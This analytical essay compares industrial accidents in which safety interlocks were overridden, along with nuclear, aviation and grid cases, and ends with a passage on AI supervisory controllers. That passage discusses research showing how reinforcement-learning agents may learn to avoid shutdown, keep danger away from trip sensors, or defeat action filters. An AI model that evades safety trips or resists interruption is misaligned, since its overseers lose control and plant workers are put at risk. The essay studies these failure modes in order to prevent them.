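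If the operators had used the timed bypass on the night of the fire, it would have ended at about 8:34 and the furnace would have tripped again, 48 minutes before anyone detected the fire. After the accident, the refinery's technical staff studied the work and concluded that five minutes had been enough. This suggests the company could have settled the disagreement beforehand by timing the job with the operators. Instead, it introduced a limit they disagreed with and left them an easy way around it.

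The override was therefore widely known. The person at the panel and the control-room operator knew about the bypass that night, and the shift leader had taken part in the original decision to restart. The company knew about the hazard, and at least the operators knew that the old switches were used regularly. AIChE describes the switches as part of the operating procedure, although operators used them without following the company's rules for managing bypasses.

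Dutch prosecutors judged Esso against the written rules. *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), a statement of facts by the public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), says that Esso should have found and corrected the cause of the pump failure before lighting the furnace, and calls the overrides "niet toegestane" (not permitted). The prosecutors treated the departure from the start-up procedure as a breach of the refinery's environmental permit.

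Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of an accident the interlock would have prevented. The interlock had just correctly stopped the furnace, and leaving it active would have kept the burners off until liquid flowed again.

The override was meant to keep the Powerformer running. Human Factors Engineering notes that a shutdown has major economic consequences and that operators are usually proud of keeping a plant going. Following the procedures would have led directly to a shutdown. The override gained less than an hour of operation and put the unit out of production for about a year. In February 2018, the authorities granted a permit to rebuild F1001 (Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland, *Kennisgeving beschikking*, 2018). Marsh reports that all six furnaces had to be demolished and rebuilt. The Energy Year's *Rotterdam refineries catch fire* reported at the time that the rest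 of the refinery kept running.

No total cost is public, but lost production alone allows a rough comparison. If a full shutdown and restart of the Powerformer would have taken three days, a year's outage is about 120 times as long. An override to avoid the shutdown would then be worthwhile only if it caused such a fire less than once in 120 uses, or about 0.8% of the time. Including the damage to the furnaces and the danger to workers would lower the acceptable chance further.

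### Formosa, Airgas and Kuraray

The explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, on 23 April 2004 shows that a simple mistake can become a disaster when an emergency override is easy to access. The plant made PVC in a row of similar reactors. According to the CSB's investigation, an operator who had been cleaning one reactor went to the floor below to drain it and probably turned the wrong way. He came to a reactor in use and full of vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that the plant kept liquid under pressure.

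An interlock kept the drain valve closed because the reactor was under pressure. The plant had provided an air hose to force the valve open in emergencies. Using it required a supervisor's permission, but nothing physically stopped an operator from connecting it. An operator used the hose, probably thinking that the reactor was empty and its valve had stuck. The contents escaped and exploded, killing five workers and severely injuring three.

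The operator overrode a working interlock to finish a cleaning job, which saved a few minutes at most. The interlock would have prevented the release. The operator could use the hose for the override without contacting a supervisor, who might have asked which reactor it was for. Managers had good reason to expect someone to open the wrong reactor's valve, because workers had done so before. The explosion destroyed much of the plant.

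On 28 August 2016, a worker at Airgas in Cantonment, Florida, was transferring nitrous oxide from a storage tank to a road trailer. Nitrous oxide can decompose explosively if it gets too hot, and a pump that runs without enough liquid can heat it. An interlock was supposed to stop the pump in that condition, but a pump has little or no flow when it starts, so starting it required bypassing the interlock.

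The CSB concluded that the pump had probably heated the nitrous oxide until it began to decompose, and that the reaction then spread to the trailer. The explosion killed the worker, who was the only employee on site. If the bypass left the pump unprotected while it overheated, an active interlock could have prevented the accident. The explosion destroyed much of the evidence, however, so this conclusion is less firm than at Esso. The bypass saved at most the time needed to start the pump properly. The loss of the plant contributed to a nitrous oxide shortage across the United States, which reduced supplies of canned whipped cream that Christmas.

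The accident at Kuraray America's plant in Pasadena, Texas, on 19 May 2018 is harder to attribute to an override. The plant was restarting after maintenance when pressure in a reactor rose too high. The relief system opened as intended and released ethylene, a flammable gas, but its outlet pointed sideways, towards an area where contractors were working. The gas caught fire and 23 people were injured.

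An interlock that might have kept the pressure below the relief point was disabled during the start-up. But the injuries also depended on where the outlet pointed and how many people were nearby. Another cause of high pressure could have burned the same workers even with every interlock active. Directing the outlet to a safe place would have protected people from every release, while restoring the interlock would only have made a release less likely.

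### The five cases compared

| Accident | What the override was meant to gain | Who knew | Would the interlock have prevented it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer, 2008 | A start-up despite a weak heater | Operators and supervisors; accounts of senior management conflict | Almost certainly, though not the faults upstream | Two killed; unit never rebuilt |
| Esso, 2017 | Continued running of the Powerformer | Field and control-room operators; use of the switches was routine | Yes; it had just stopped the furnace | No injuries; about a year's outage |
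| Formosa, 2004 | Draining of a reactor that the operator thought was empty | Probably only the operator | Yes; it was holding the valve closed | Five killed; much of the plant destroyed |
| Airgas, 2016 | The start of a pump | The bypass was part of starting the pump | Probably, if it worked as intended | One killed; national shortage of nitrous oxide |
| Kuraray, 2018 | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly; a safer relief outlet would have protected the workers | 23 injured |

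Four of the five accidents happened while people were starting or restarting equipment. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an override adds far more risk when demands are frequent. In the fifth, at Formosa, the operator's mistake created the demand, and the override coincided with it because the same misunderstanding led to both.

The production at stake was small in every case where the purpose is known, but the people involved were not weighing it against a year's outage or several deaths. The Bayer operators thought the vessel contained almost no methomyl, the Esso crew distrusted its flow meters, and the Formosa operator probably thought the reactor was empty. If they had been right, each override would have been fairly harmless. A laboratory result, a pump status light or a label on the reactor might have corrected these beliefs, but a warning about the consequences of accidents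 would not have.

Several people at Bayer and Esso were familiar with the override, but this made it seem normal and did not prevent the accidents either. At Formosa, it would have helped if one more person had known before the operator acted. A second person is a useful check only if they look at the plant's condition and don't just confirm that the override is usual.

### What the investigators recommended

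After the Bayer explosion, the CSB asked the company to change its hazard analyses so that each accident scenario covers what happens if somebody deliberately bypasses a safeguard. This addresses the failure of the 2005 team, which had counted the interlocks as protection without asking whether operators used them.

Bayer changed its procedures by July 2011 but took until March 2017 to show that it had updated the analyses at all its US plants. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records that the board accepted this and closed the recommendation in July 2017, almost nine years after the explosion. Bayer had followed the normal five-year cycle for revising these analyses. Starting with the interlocks that operators were already bypassing would have been faster.

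The board also asked Bayer to revise its operating procedures to cover start-up and other unusual conditions, and to commission an independent study of its control rooms, including fatigue and training. It wanted the local health department to set up an inspection programme, funded by the plants, with the power to demand changes. Federal inspectors had cited the site for poor hazard analysis in 2005, before the accident, but had not checked that Bayer had fully corrected the problem.

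Esso fitted key locks to all the bypass switches at its refinery that had no timer, and supervisors hold the keys. This prevents operators from using the switches as they did in 2017, provided that supervisors do not hand over the keys as freely as supervisors at Bayer shared their log-ons. Marsh advises more strictly that nobody should disable a safety-critical trip except for maintenance or testing, whereas AIChE's advice, described earlier, allows a timed bypass for start-up.

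Marsh's rule would have prevented the Esso fire, but it works only where the plant can start with the trip active. At Bayer, the rule would have stopped production until somebody repaired the heater or reviewed the limit. That would have been the right result, but the company would have had to accept the delay.

The alarms are a separate problem, and Marsh recommends limiting high-priority ones to a number that one operator can follow. Human Factors Engineering also asks why the crew distrusted the flow meters and whether the meters had given false alarms in the preceding weeks. It criticises the public investigations for leaving such questions unanswered. Without answers, it is hard to know whether the refinery has removed the reason for the override or only made the switch harder to use.

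### Why accident reports cannot give the risk of an override

This section covers only overrides that caused or contributed to an accident. When operators bypass an interlock, finish the start-up and restore the interlock without incident, no accident investigation follows. Accident reports can therefore show that a particular override was dangerous, but not how often overrides lead to accidents.

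The missing information is how common overrides are when nothing goes wrong. Let a be the share of start-up accidents that involve an override, and p the share of all start-ups that do. The accident rate with an override, compared with the rate without one, is:

relative risk = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Suppose investigators find an override in half of all start-up accidents, so a is 0.5. The meaning of this finding depends entirely on p.

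| Share of all start-ups with an override | Accident rate with an override, relative to the rate without |
|---|---|
| 50% | The same |
| 10% | 9 times as high |
| 1% | 99 times as high |

Even a high ratio would not prove that overrides caused the difference. Crews may use overrides mostly when equipment is already faulty, as at Bayer, and faulty equipment raises the accident rate on its own. A fair comparison would need start-ups with similar faults, some with the interlock active and some with it overridden.

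The published cases are selective in other ways too. The CSB mainly investigates severe accidents, so a bypass that causes a small leak may never appear in a public report. Companies also influence what becomes public. Bayer claimed that many of its documents contained protected security information, which delayed a public meeting. Its president later admitted to Congress that the company had acted partly to prevent a debate about methyl isocyanate. Investigators are also unlikely to examine an override that prevents harm, for example by avoiding a dangerous restart after a false trip.

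Operators mostly see overrides that end well, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a crew has used a bypass 200 times without an accident, the chance of an accident could still be as high as 1.5% per use, because at that rate about one in 20 runs of 200 uses would be free of accidents. A 1.5% chance is nearly twice the 0.8% at which the override at Esso would stop being worthwhile, assuming a three-day shutdown.

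The investigators' findings about how these accidents happened do not depend on how often operators had used overrides safely. At Esso, for example, the low-flow interlock had shut the furnace down, and operators could not have relit the burners without the bypass. Researchers could calculate how often overrides lead to accidents only if companies published their override records, including those for uneventful overrides.

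## When the operator was wrong and when the automatic system was wrong

In most of the accidents described so far, people were wrong to override the interlock. These accidents suggest making protective systems impossible to override, but that rule has to be tested against cases where an automatic system acted on a false reading or did harm while working exactly as its designers intended. Some of these cases come from outside the process industries.

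### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Pumps started automatically to replace the lost cooling water, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods, and the core was severely damaged.

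The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a vessel of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid at 500 to 600 °F. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to treat a high level there as a sign that the reactor had enough water.

This is usually true, but not when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. The open valve lowered the pressure, so water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the total amount of water fell. The operators feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. Reducing the flow would have been sensible if the system had really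 been filling.

About 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. At full flow, the pumps could have supplied three times that much, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

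The automatic system responded correctly with less information than the operators had. It acted on low pressure and did not use the pressurizer level. The operators could see both readings, which contradicted each other, and they trusted the level because their training had emphasised it. A light on the control panel also misled them, because it showed that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed.

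Other investigations blamed "operator error", because the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed, but thought that this did not explain the fundamental causes. It judged the plant's training inadequate, even though the training met the regulator's standard and the plant's candidates scored above the national average in licensing exams. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at reactors from the same manufacturer. After one similar incident in 1977, a senior engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning, written 13 months before the accident, was not passed on. Locking the injection pumps on would have saved the core, and passing on the warning probably would have too.

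### The protections disabled at Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine generator, slowing down after losing its steam, could power pumps for the 40 to 50 seconds until the diesel generators took over. The reactor was supposed to be producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat during the test, but its power fell to 30 megawatts during preparations. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts. The test began at 1:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

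The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked its safety advisory group, INSAG, to explain the Chernobyl accident. INSAG's first report, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), relied on evidence from Soviet experts. INSAG revised that account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which also reprints two later Soviet investigations. INSAG's two reports differ sharply about the protections that the operators had disabled or altered.

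| Protection | What the operators did | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Closed its valves the previous afternoon | A breach of safety principles, but no role before the core broke up | The chief engineer had approved it; no effect on the accident |
| Reactor trip on low water in the steam drums, which separate steam from water | Left a lower trip point in force instead of the stricter one | Operators disabled the trip | The trip still worked at the lower level; no effect |
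| Trip on low steam pressure | Lowered the trip point by about 9% | Operators disabled a reactor trip | The rules allowed this, and the device stopped the turbine, not the reactor |
| Reactor trip on loss of both turbines | Blocked it | A key violation; the trip "would have saved the reactor" | The rules required the block at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |

None of these overrides now seems to have decided the outcome. A chronology in Nuclear Engineering International concludes that blocking the turbine trip probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds. This is because every reactor trip used the same dangerous control rods.

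Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started back down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The effect was large because nearly all the rods started from the top. A second flaw amplified it, because more steam in the cooling water sped up the reaction, which made more steam.

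INSAG calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the surge but does not claim to know exactly what began it. The slowing pumps had already increased the amount of steam.

The protection that failed was therefore the emergency shutdown, which nobody had bypassed. The operators had undermined it by withdrawing rods to keep the power up, an ordinary control action that no key switch or bypass permit would have caught. The rules required them to shut down if the rods left in the core were worth fewer than 15 fully inserted ones, and they had broken that limit for hours. But the instrument that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators thought the limit was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it, and the reactor did not trip when they crossed it.

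One of the Soviet investigations reprinted in 1992 describes how the same accident could have happened without operators overriding anything. If the reactor had been running at full power with a permitted number of rods inserted, and an automatic system had cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts, the margin could have fallen below 15 rods about an hour later. Any attempt to shut down the reactor could then have caused the accident.

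### How the blame moved towards the design

In 1986 INSAG called the operators' errors and violations the major factors in the Chernobyl accident. It found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. The Soviet delegation had not mentioned the fault in the control rods, although engineers had discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about the fault and promised changes, but did not make them.

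The 1992 report puts more weight on the reactor's design and on weak regulation, but INSAG still considered some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to go ahead with the test at 200 megawatts when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that even the revised account was wrong about how the water boiled in the core. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but that does not show he was wrong about the boiling.

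The Soviet investigators also linked the accident to production. They wrote that when designers had to choose between shutting a unit down and keeping it running, they usually chose to keep it running and relied on the operator for protection. For example, the trip on low water in the steam drums had two trip points for different conditions. The designers ruled out automatic switching between them because it would have shut the reactor down during some disturbances. Operators had to switch it by hand with a key, and on the night of the accident they did not.

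After the accident, the Soviet authorities introduced a two-key system and an operating rule to stop people bypassing emergency protection while a reactor was at power. To address what had destroyed the reactor, they also redesigned the control rods, sped up their insertion and changed the fuel and absorbers so that steam had less effect on the reaction. The two-key system is sensible, but it guards against a kind of override that made no difference at Chernobyl.

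### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic function acted on a false reading, and the pilots had good reason to override it. The crashes, of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people.

The function, called MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft handle predictably when its nose was very high. When the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight, which made it a 1oo1 arrangement in the terms used earlier for trips. On both flights that sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each push could last nearly ten seconds.

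The pilots could reverse MCAS's nose-down push with switches on the control column, or turn off the tail's electric motor. On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The Ethiopian crew turned the motor off, as Boeing's procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. The motor came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

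These pilots had better information than MCAS used, since the instruments on the other side of the cockpit were correct, but they lacked time and a clear understanding of the fault. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews faced several alarms with a single cause. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down push within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption did not include the other alarms. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

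Recording an override matters even when the override was right. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew turned off the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta. The override worked, but the crew's entry in the maintenance log did not mention it, so the next crew took off without knowing that the aircraft had been flyable only with the motor off.

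Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, which is close to 2oo2 voting. Such voting would be a poor choice for many furnace trips, because a furnace that has lost its flow must trip, but it suits MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without the function. The redesigned system also pushes only once each time the angle rises, and never harder than the pilots can resist.

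### Generators that protected themselves in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left Spain and Portugal without power for up to 16 hours. Some of the generators involved were set to trip below the required limits, as described earlier. The remaining questions are whether these trips made the collapse worse and whether a person could have stopped it.

The automatic disconnections made the high voltage worse. Many of the generators were absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Absorbing it holds the voltage down. When a generator disconnected because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused the next generator to disconnect.

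ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the official investigation, gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. At 12:33:16 it lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and a second later another 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss near Granada, the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

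At least ten of the trips broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some generators measured the voltage away from the point where they joined the grid and disconnected during swings they should have stayed connected through. Slides from a Spanish analysis committee, *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, also describe some disconnections as apparently improper.

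It is less clear how much the early trips contributed. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as admitting that it could not identify the cause of some trips because the owners had no fault records. Correct settings might only have delayed the cascade, because the grid's rules left so little margin and the voltage was climbing past 435 kilovolts. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

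Red Eléctrica (2026) says the final report clears it and lists incorrect generator disconnections among the root causes. The company is responsible for running the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in that reading. The ENTSO-E panel explicitly avoided assigning liability.

People could hardly have intervened in 24 seconds, as the blackout showed. Operators had to connect the grid's shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automating the reactors.

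Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help either, because engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and not for a rapid rise in voltage. Spain needed different automatic equipment and better settings, chosen long before the emergency. The authority to override the generators' trips would not have helped control room operators that afternoon.

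### What an operator must know to improve on a trip

An override helps when the operator has information that the automatic system lacks, and time to use it. The value of that information can be put roughly into numbers. Let p be the share of trip signals that are genuine, c the chance that the operator overrides a false signal, and m the chance that the operator mistakenly overrides a genuine one. If F is the cost of a false trip and A the cost of an accident, allowing overrides reduces the expected cost when:

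(1 − p) × c × F > p × m × A

Rearranged, this becomes:

c ÷ m > (A ÷ F) × p ÷ (1 − p)

The ratio c ÷ m measures how well the operator can tell false signals from genuine ones. An operator who overrides 90% of false signals and 10% of genuine ones has a ratio of 9. If the operator judges from the same faulty reading as the trip, they cannot tell the two apart, so the ratio is 1.

In the earlier furnace example, flow is lost 0.1 times a year and a false trip costs $500,000. The table gives the ratio an operator needs with a good flow meter and with a bad one, for accidents as costly as those at Texas City and Martinez.

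| False signals from the meter | Ratio needed with a $10 million accident | Ratio needed with a $350 million accident |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 40 | 1,400 |
| One a month | Less than 1 | 6 |

If the meter is good and the accident would be severe, an override is justified only when the operator is 1,400 times as likely to override a false signal as a genuine one, a standard hardly anyone could meet. An ordinary operator does better than the automatic trip when the meter is bad, which helps explain why experienced crews can sincerely believe their overrides are reasonable. Replacing the bad meter with a good one removes the argument for letting them override the trip.

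The calculation assumes that overriding a genuine trip always leads to an accident. Other layers of protection would lower the required ratio, but if they had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the ratio would still be 140 for the good meter and the severe accident.

At Three Mile Island, the ratio for that type of leak was probably below 1, because the rising water level made operators more likely to cut the flow of cooling water just when the reactor needed it. They had over two hours to find the mistake, so having time was not enough. The 737 MAX crews could have had a high ratio in calm conditions, but they had only a few minutes, with several alarms active and MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down.

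### Hard lock-out or discretion

One argument for a hard lock-out, which prevents anyone from overriding a protective function while the plant is running, is that designers have more time to think than operators do. Edward Frederick, an operator at Three Mile Island, later observed that engineers may study the first minute of an accident for hours or even weeks, while an operator has to act during it. INSAG concluded in 1986 that plants should be as far as possible invulnerable to operator error and to deliberate violations. A lock-out also protects operators from pressure to keep producing, because they can't override the protective function even if someone asks them to.

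However, a lock's value depends on the quality of the analysis behind it. Chernobyl's designers had not studied the reactor's safety at low power, and Boeing had not tested MCAS with the alarms that a failed sensor would cause. Locking such a system leaves the designer's mistake in place until somebody changes the equipment. If pilots had been unable to turn off the 737 MAX's tail motor, the crew that reached Jakarta might have crashed as well. In a process plant, a lock that blocks necessary work can also lead people to use jumper wires and other overrides that the control room cannot see.

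Supporters of discretion add that no designer can foresee everything, so somebody at the plant needs the authority to depart from the plan. This is a good argument for letting people do more than the automatic system does, such as shutting the plant down before any limit is reached, but a weaker one for letting them prevent a shutdown. The 1986 IAEA report makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends that automatic protection overrule operators when safety is seriously threatened, but also that operators have enough information to start the safety actions by hand if the automation fails.

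The distinction works well for a furnace, where cutting the fuel is nearly always safe. It works less well where stopping is itself hazardous, and it fails where no safe state exists. An aircraft cannot shut down in mid-air, so its pilots need to be able to switch off an automatic function that is flying it into the ground. At Chernobyl the shutdown itself was dangerous, and no rule about overrides could have made up for that.

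An override that becomes available only when an independent measurement supports it is a compromise between the lock and full discretion. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator told operators of similar reactors to leave automatic injection running until, among other conditions, the cooling water was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. Operators could still reduce the flow, but a high level in the pressurizer was no longer enough reason to do so. At Esso, an equivalent rule would have kept the bypass unavailable until the pump was running or a second flow meter showed liquid moving through the furnace. Under such a rule, a plant loses production when the independent instrument fails. The plant must also have such an instrument, and Three Mile Island had none that directly measured the water level in the core.

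## How an AI controller trades production against safety margin

In principle, an override leaves a trace, such as a moved switch, a signed permit or a light in the control room. A plant can also become more dangerous with every automatic trip still in service, because it runs closer to its limits and needs the trips more often. Managers have always been able to run a plant closer to its limits, but a computer that continuously searches for the most productive way to run it can get closer still, and do so faster.

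An AI system in this position is a supervisory agent, which changes targets and starts or stops equipment. It operates above the basic control system and below the protective system. Many such agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward over time.

### More demands without an override

The furnace described earlier has a high-temperature trip at 1,100 °F. A loss of flow heats the tubes by 20 °F a minute, so at a normal temperature of 1,000 °F the operators have five minutes to correct the fault before the trip acts. If the flow fails once a year and the operators succeed nine times out of ten, the rate HSE assumes for a well-designed system, there are 0.1 demands a year on the trip.

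Now an agent with steadier control raises the normal temperature to 1,050 °F, because a hotter furnace makes more product. The operators have only two and a half minutes. If that is too short for them to correct anything, every loss of flow reaches the trip, and demands rise to 1 a year. With a PFD of 0.005, the earlier figure of one dangerous event in 2,000 years becomes:

1 × 0.005 = 0.005 dangerous events a year, or one in 200 years

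The rate is ten times higher, although nobody has changed or overridden the trip. At the old demand rate, adding the same risk would have taken about 400 hours of overrides a year, and staff who track override hours would have noticed. The furnace is also now at the limit of what the trip's SIL covers, because the PFD bands apply to functions needed no more than about once a year.

The agent has not malfunctioned. If its objective includes production but gives no value to the margin between 1,050 °F and the limit, nothing in the objective discourages it from using up that margin.

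### What the hotter furnace is worth

Suppose the extra 50 °F earns $500,000 a year and each trip costs $20,000, because the plant can restart within hours. The 0.9 extra demands a year cause almost 0.9 extra trips, which cost about $18,000. That leaves a gain of $482,000. The change also adds 0.0045 dangerous events a year, so the accident cost at which it stops paying is:

$482,000 ÷ 0.0045 = about $107 million

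The change still gains $437,000 a year on average if an accident costs $10 million, as at Texas City, but loses about $1.1 million a year if it costs $350 million, as at Martinez. The break-even accident cost falls from $107 million to about $12 million if a trip costs $500,000, the figure used in earlier examples. Quicker, cheaper restarts therefore make running near the limit more attractive, though they are normally good for a plant.

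An agent that learns from plant records will probably never learn the cost of an accident, because even at the higher accident rate, a plant has a 95% chance of running for ten years without one. The records would then show only the $482,000 gain. Operators who use a bypass every week have the same problem, but an agent's designer can add the missing cost to its objective.

### A fixed penalty or a limit on harm

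The simplest way to do this is to subtract a fixed penalty c for each trip:

maximise: expected production − c × expected trips

The alternative is to state how much harm is acceptable:

maximise: expected production, subject to expected dangerous events ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2025) describes the constrained form as the prevalent approach in safe reinforcement learning research.

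A fixed penalty per demand and a limit on demands can produce very different behaviour. Suppose the company accepts one dangerous event in 1,000 years, which allows 0.2 demands a year, and the agent can choose only between 1,000 °F and 1,050 °F. Almost every demand causes a trip, so penalising either has nearly the same effect. If the penalty is below about $536,000 per demand, on top of the $20,000 in lost production, the agent runs hot all year and causes five times the allowed number of demands. Above that, it runs cool all year, causes half the allowed number and gives up all the extra production. No fixed penalty makes it run hot for just the 41 days a year that would meet the limit and earn about $54,000.

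If the furnace can run at many temperatures, the agent's choice may not jump so abruptly, but the penalty still sets how much extra production justifies a given amount of harm, without limiting the total harm. If product prices rise and running the furnace hotter becomes worth $1 million a year, a $600,000 penalty that was once enough to keep the agent at 1,000 °F will no longer be enough.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are an unreliable way to enforce requirements in deep learning. In one experiment, they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. A method that adjusts the penalty during training hit it in 15 of 20 settings. They also argue that a fixed penalty weakens accountability, because someone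 can relax a safety requirement by lowering a coefficient and call it tuning. In a plant, that would be like moving a trip point without an engineering review.

They accept that penalties suit preferences that have no clear threshold. Avoiding false trips is a reasonable example. An agent could therefore be penalized for false trips and given a fixed limit on dangerous events. Safety standards already impose these priorities on designers.

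### The multiplier as a price

A common method for solving the constrained problem replaces the fixed penalty with one that moves. The agent maximises:

expected production − λ × (expected dangerous events − d)

The multiplier λ rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it, but λ never drops below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

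For the furnace, it is easier to put the price on demands. Suppose the price changes by $100,000 × (demands − 0.2) after each simulated year.

| Simulated year | Price per demand at the start of the year | Temperature the agent chooses | Demands a year | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | $0, rising to $480,000 | 1,050 °F | 1 | +$80,000 each year |
| 8 to 10 | $560,000, falling to $540,000 | 1,000 °F | 0.1 | −$10,000 each year |
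| 11 | $530,000 | 1,050 °F | 1 | +$80,000 |
| 12 to 19 | $610,000, falling to $540,000 | 1,000 °F | 0.1 | −$10,000 each year |

From year 11 the pattern repeats, with one hot year in every nine, and demands average exactly 0.2 a year. The price keeps moving above and below $536,000 per demand. Dividing that figure by the PFD gives $107 million per dangerous event, the same as the break-even accident cost. By accepting one dangerous event in 1,000 years, the company has in effect valued an accident at $107 million, given what this furnace can earn. If running the furnace hotter became more profitable, the price would rise but the limit would not change.

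The agent broke the limit for the first seven years, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator. The approach is guaranteed to converge on the best policy only with unlimited data (*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, 2026). On a real furnace that meets its limit, a demand occurs once in five years on average, which is far too rare to guide adjustments to the penalty.

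The limit also applies only to the average. During the hot years, the accident rate is five times the rate the company accepted. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls this statistical safety and contrasts it with hard safety, in which the process stays within its limits at every step. Chemical plants typically need hard safety while the agent is learning and afterwards, and the standard constrained methods do not provide it.

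### Why a trip can become an obstacle

A trip stops production and therefore the controller's reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems for learning agents, explains that if shutdown brings a return of zero, an agent does better by preventing shutdown when continuing would bring a positive return, and by causing it when continuing would bring a negative one.

An agent can reduce trips by keeping the furnace away from its limits, as the designer wants, or by keeping the danger away from the trip's sensor, as the open valve at Martinez did by accident. An agent controlling such a valve might learn that certain positions lead to fewer trips. It could learn this without any concept of deception, because those positions would have earned more reward in training.

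Raising the penalty on trips strengthens both incentives. With the furnace at 1,050 °F, disabling the trip saves about $20,000 a year until the first accident, and a higher penalty per trip makes disabling it more valuable. A penalty on demands avoids this side effect if a separate sensor counts them, because it still counts them when the trip is disabled.

There is some experimental evidence that learning systems find such routes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cite earlier work in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions. The filter was a learned model and was probably easier to fool than a pressure switch wired to a valve.

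### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that learn neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions. One of their examples is a warehouse robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Because it often rains, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it back half the times it goes out. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

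An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates of future reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, adds the reward it has just received to the estimated value of the best action available next, even if an interruption then forces a different one. Interruptions therefore do not lower its estimates. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the estimated value of the action actually taken next, so it gives lower estimates to situations that often lead to interruption.

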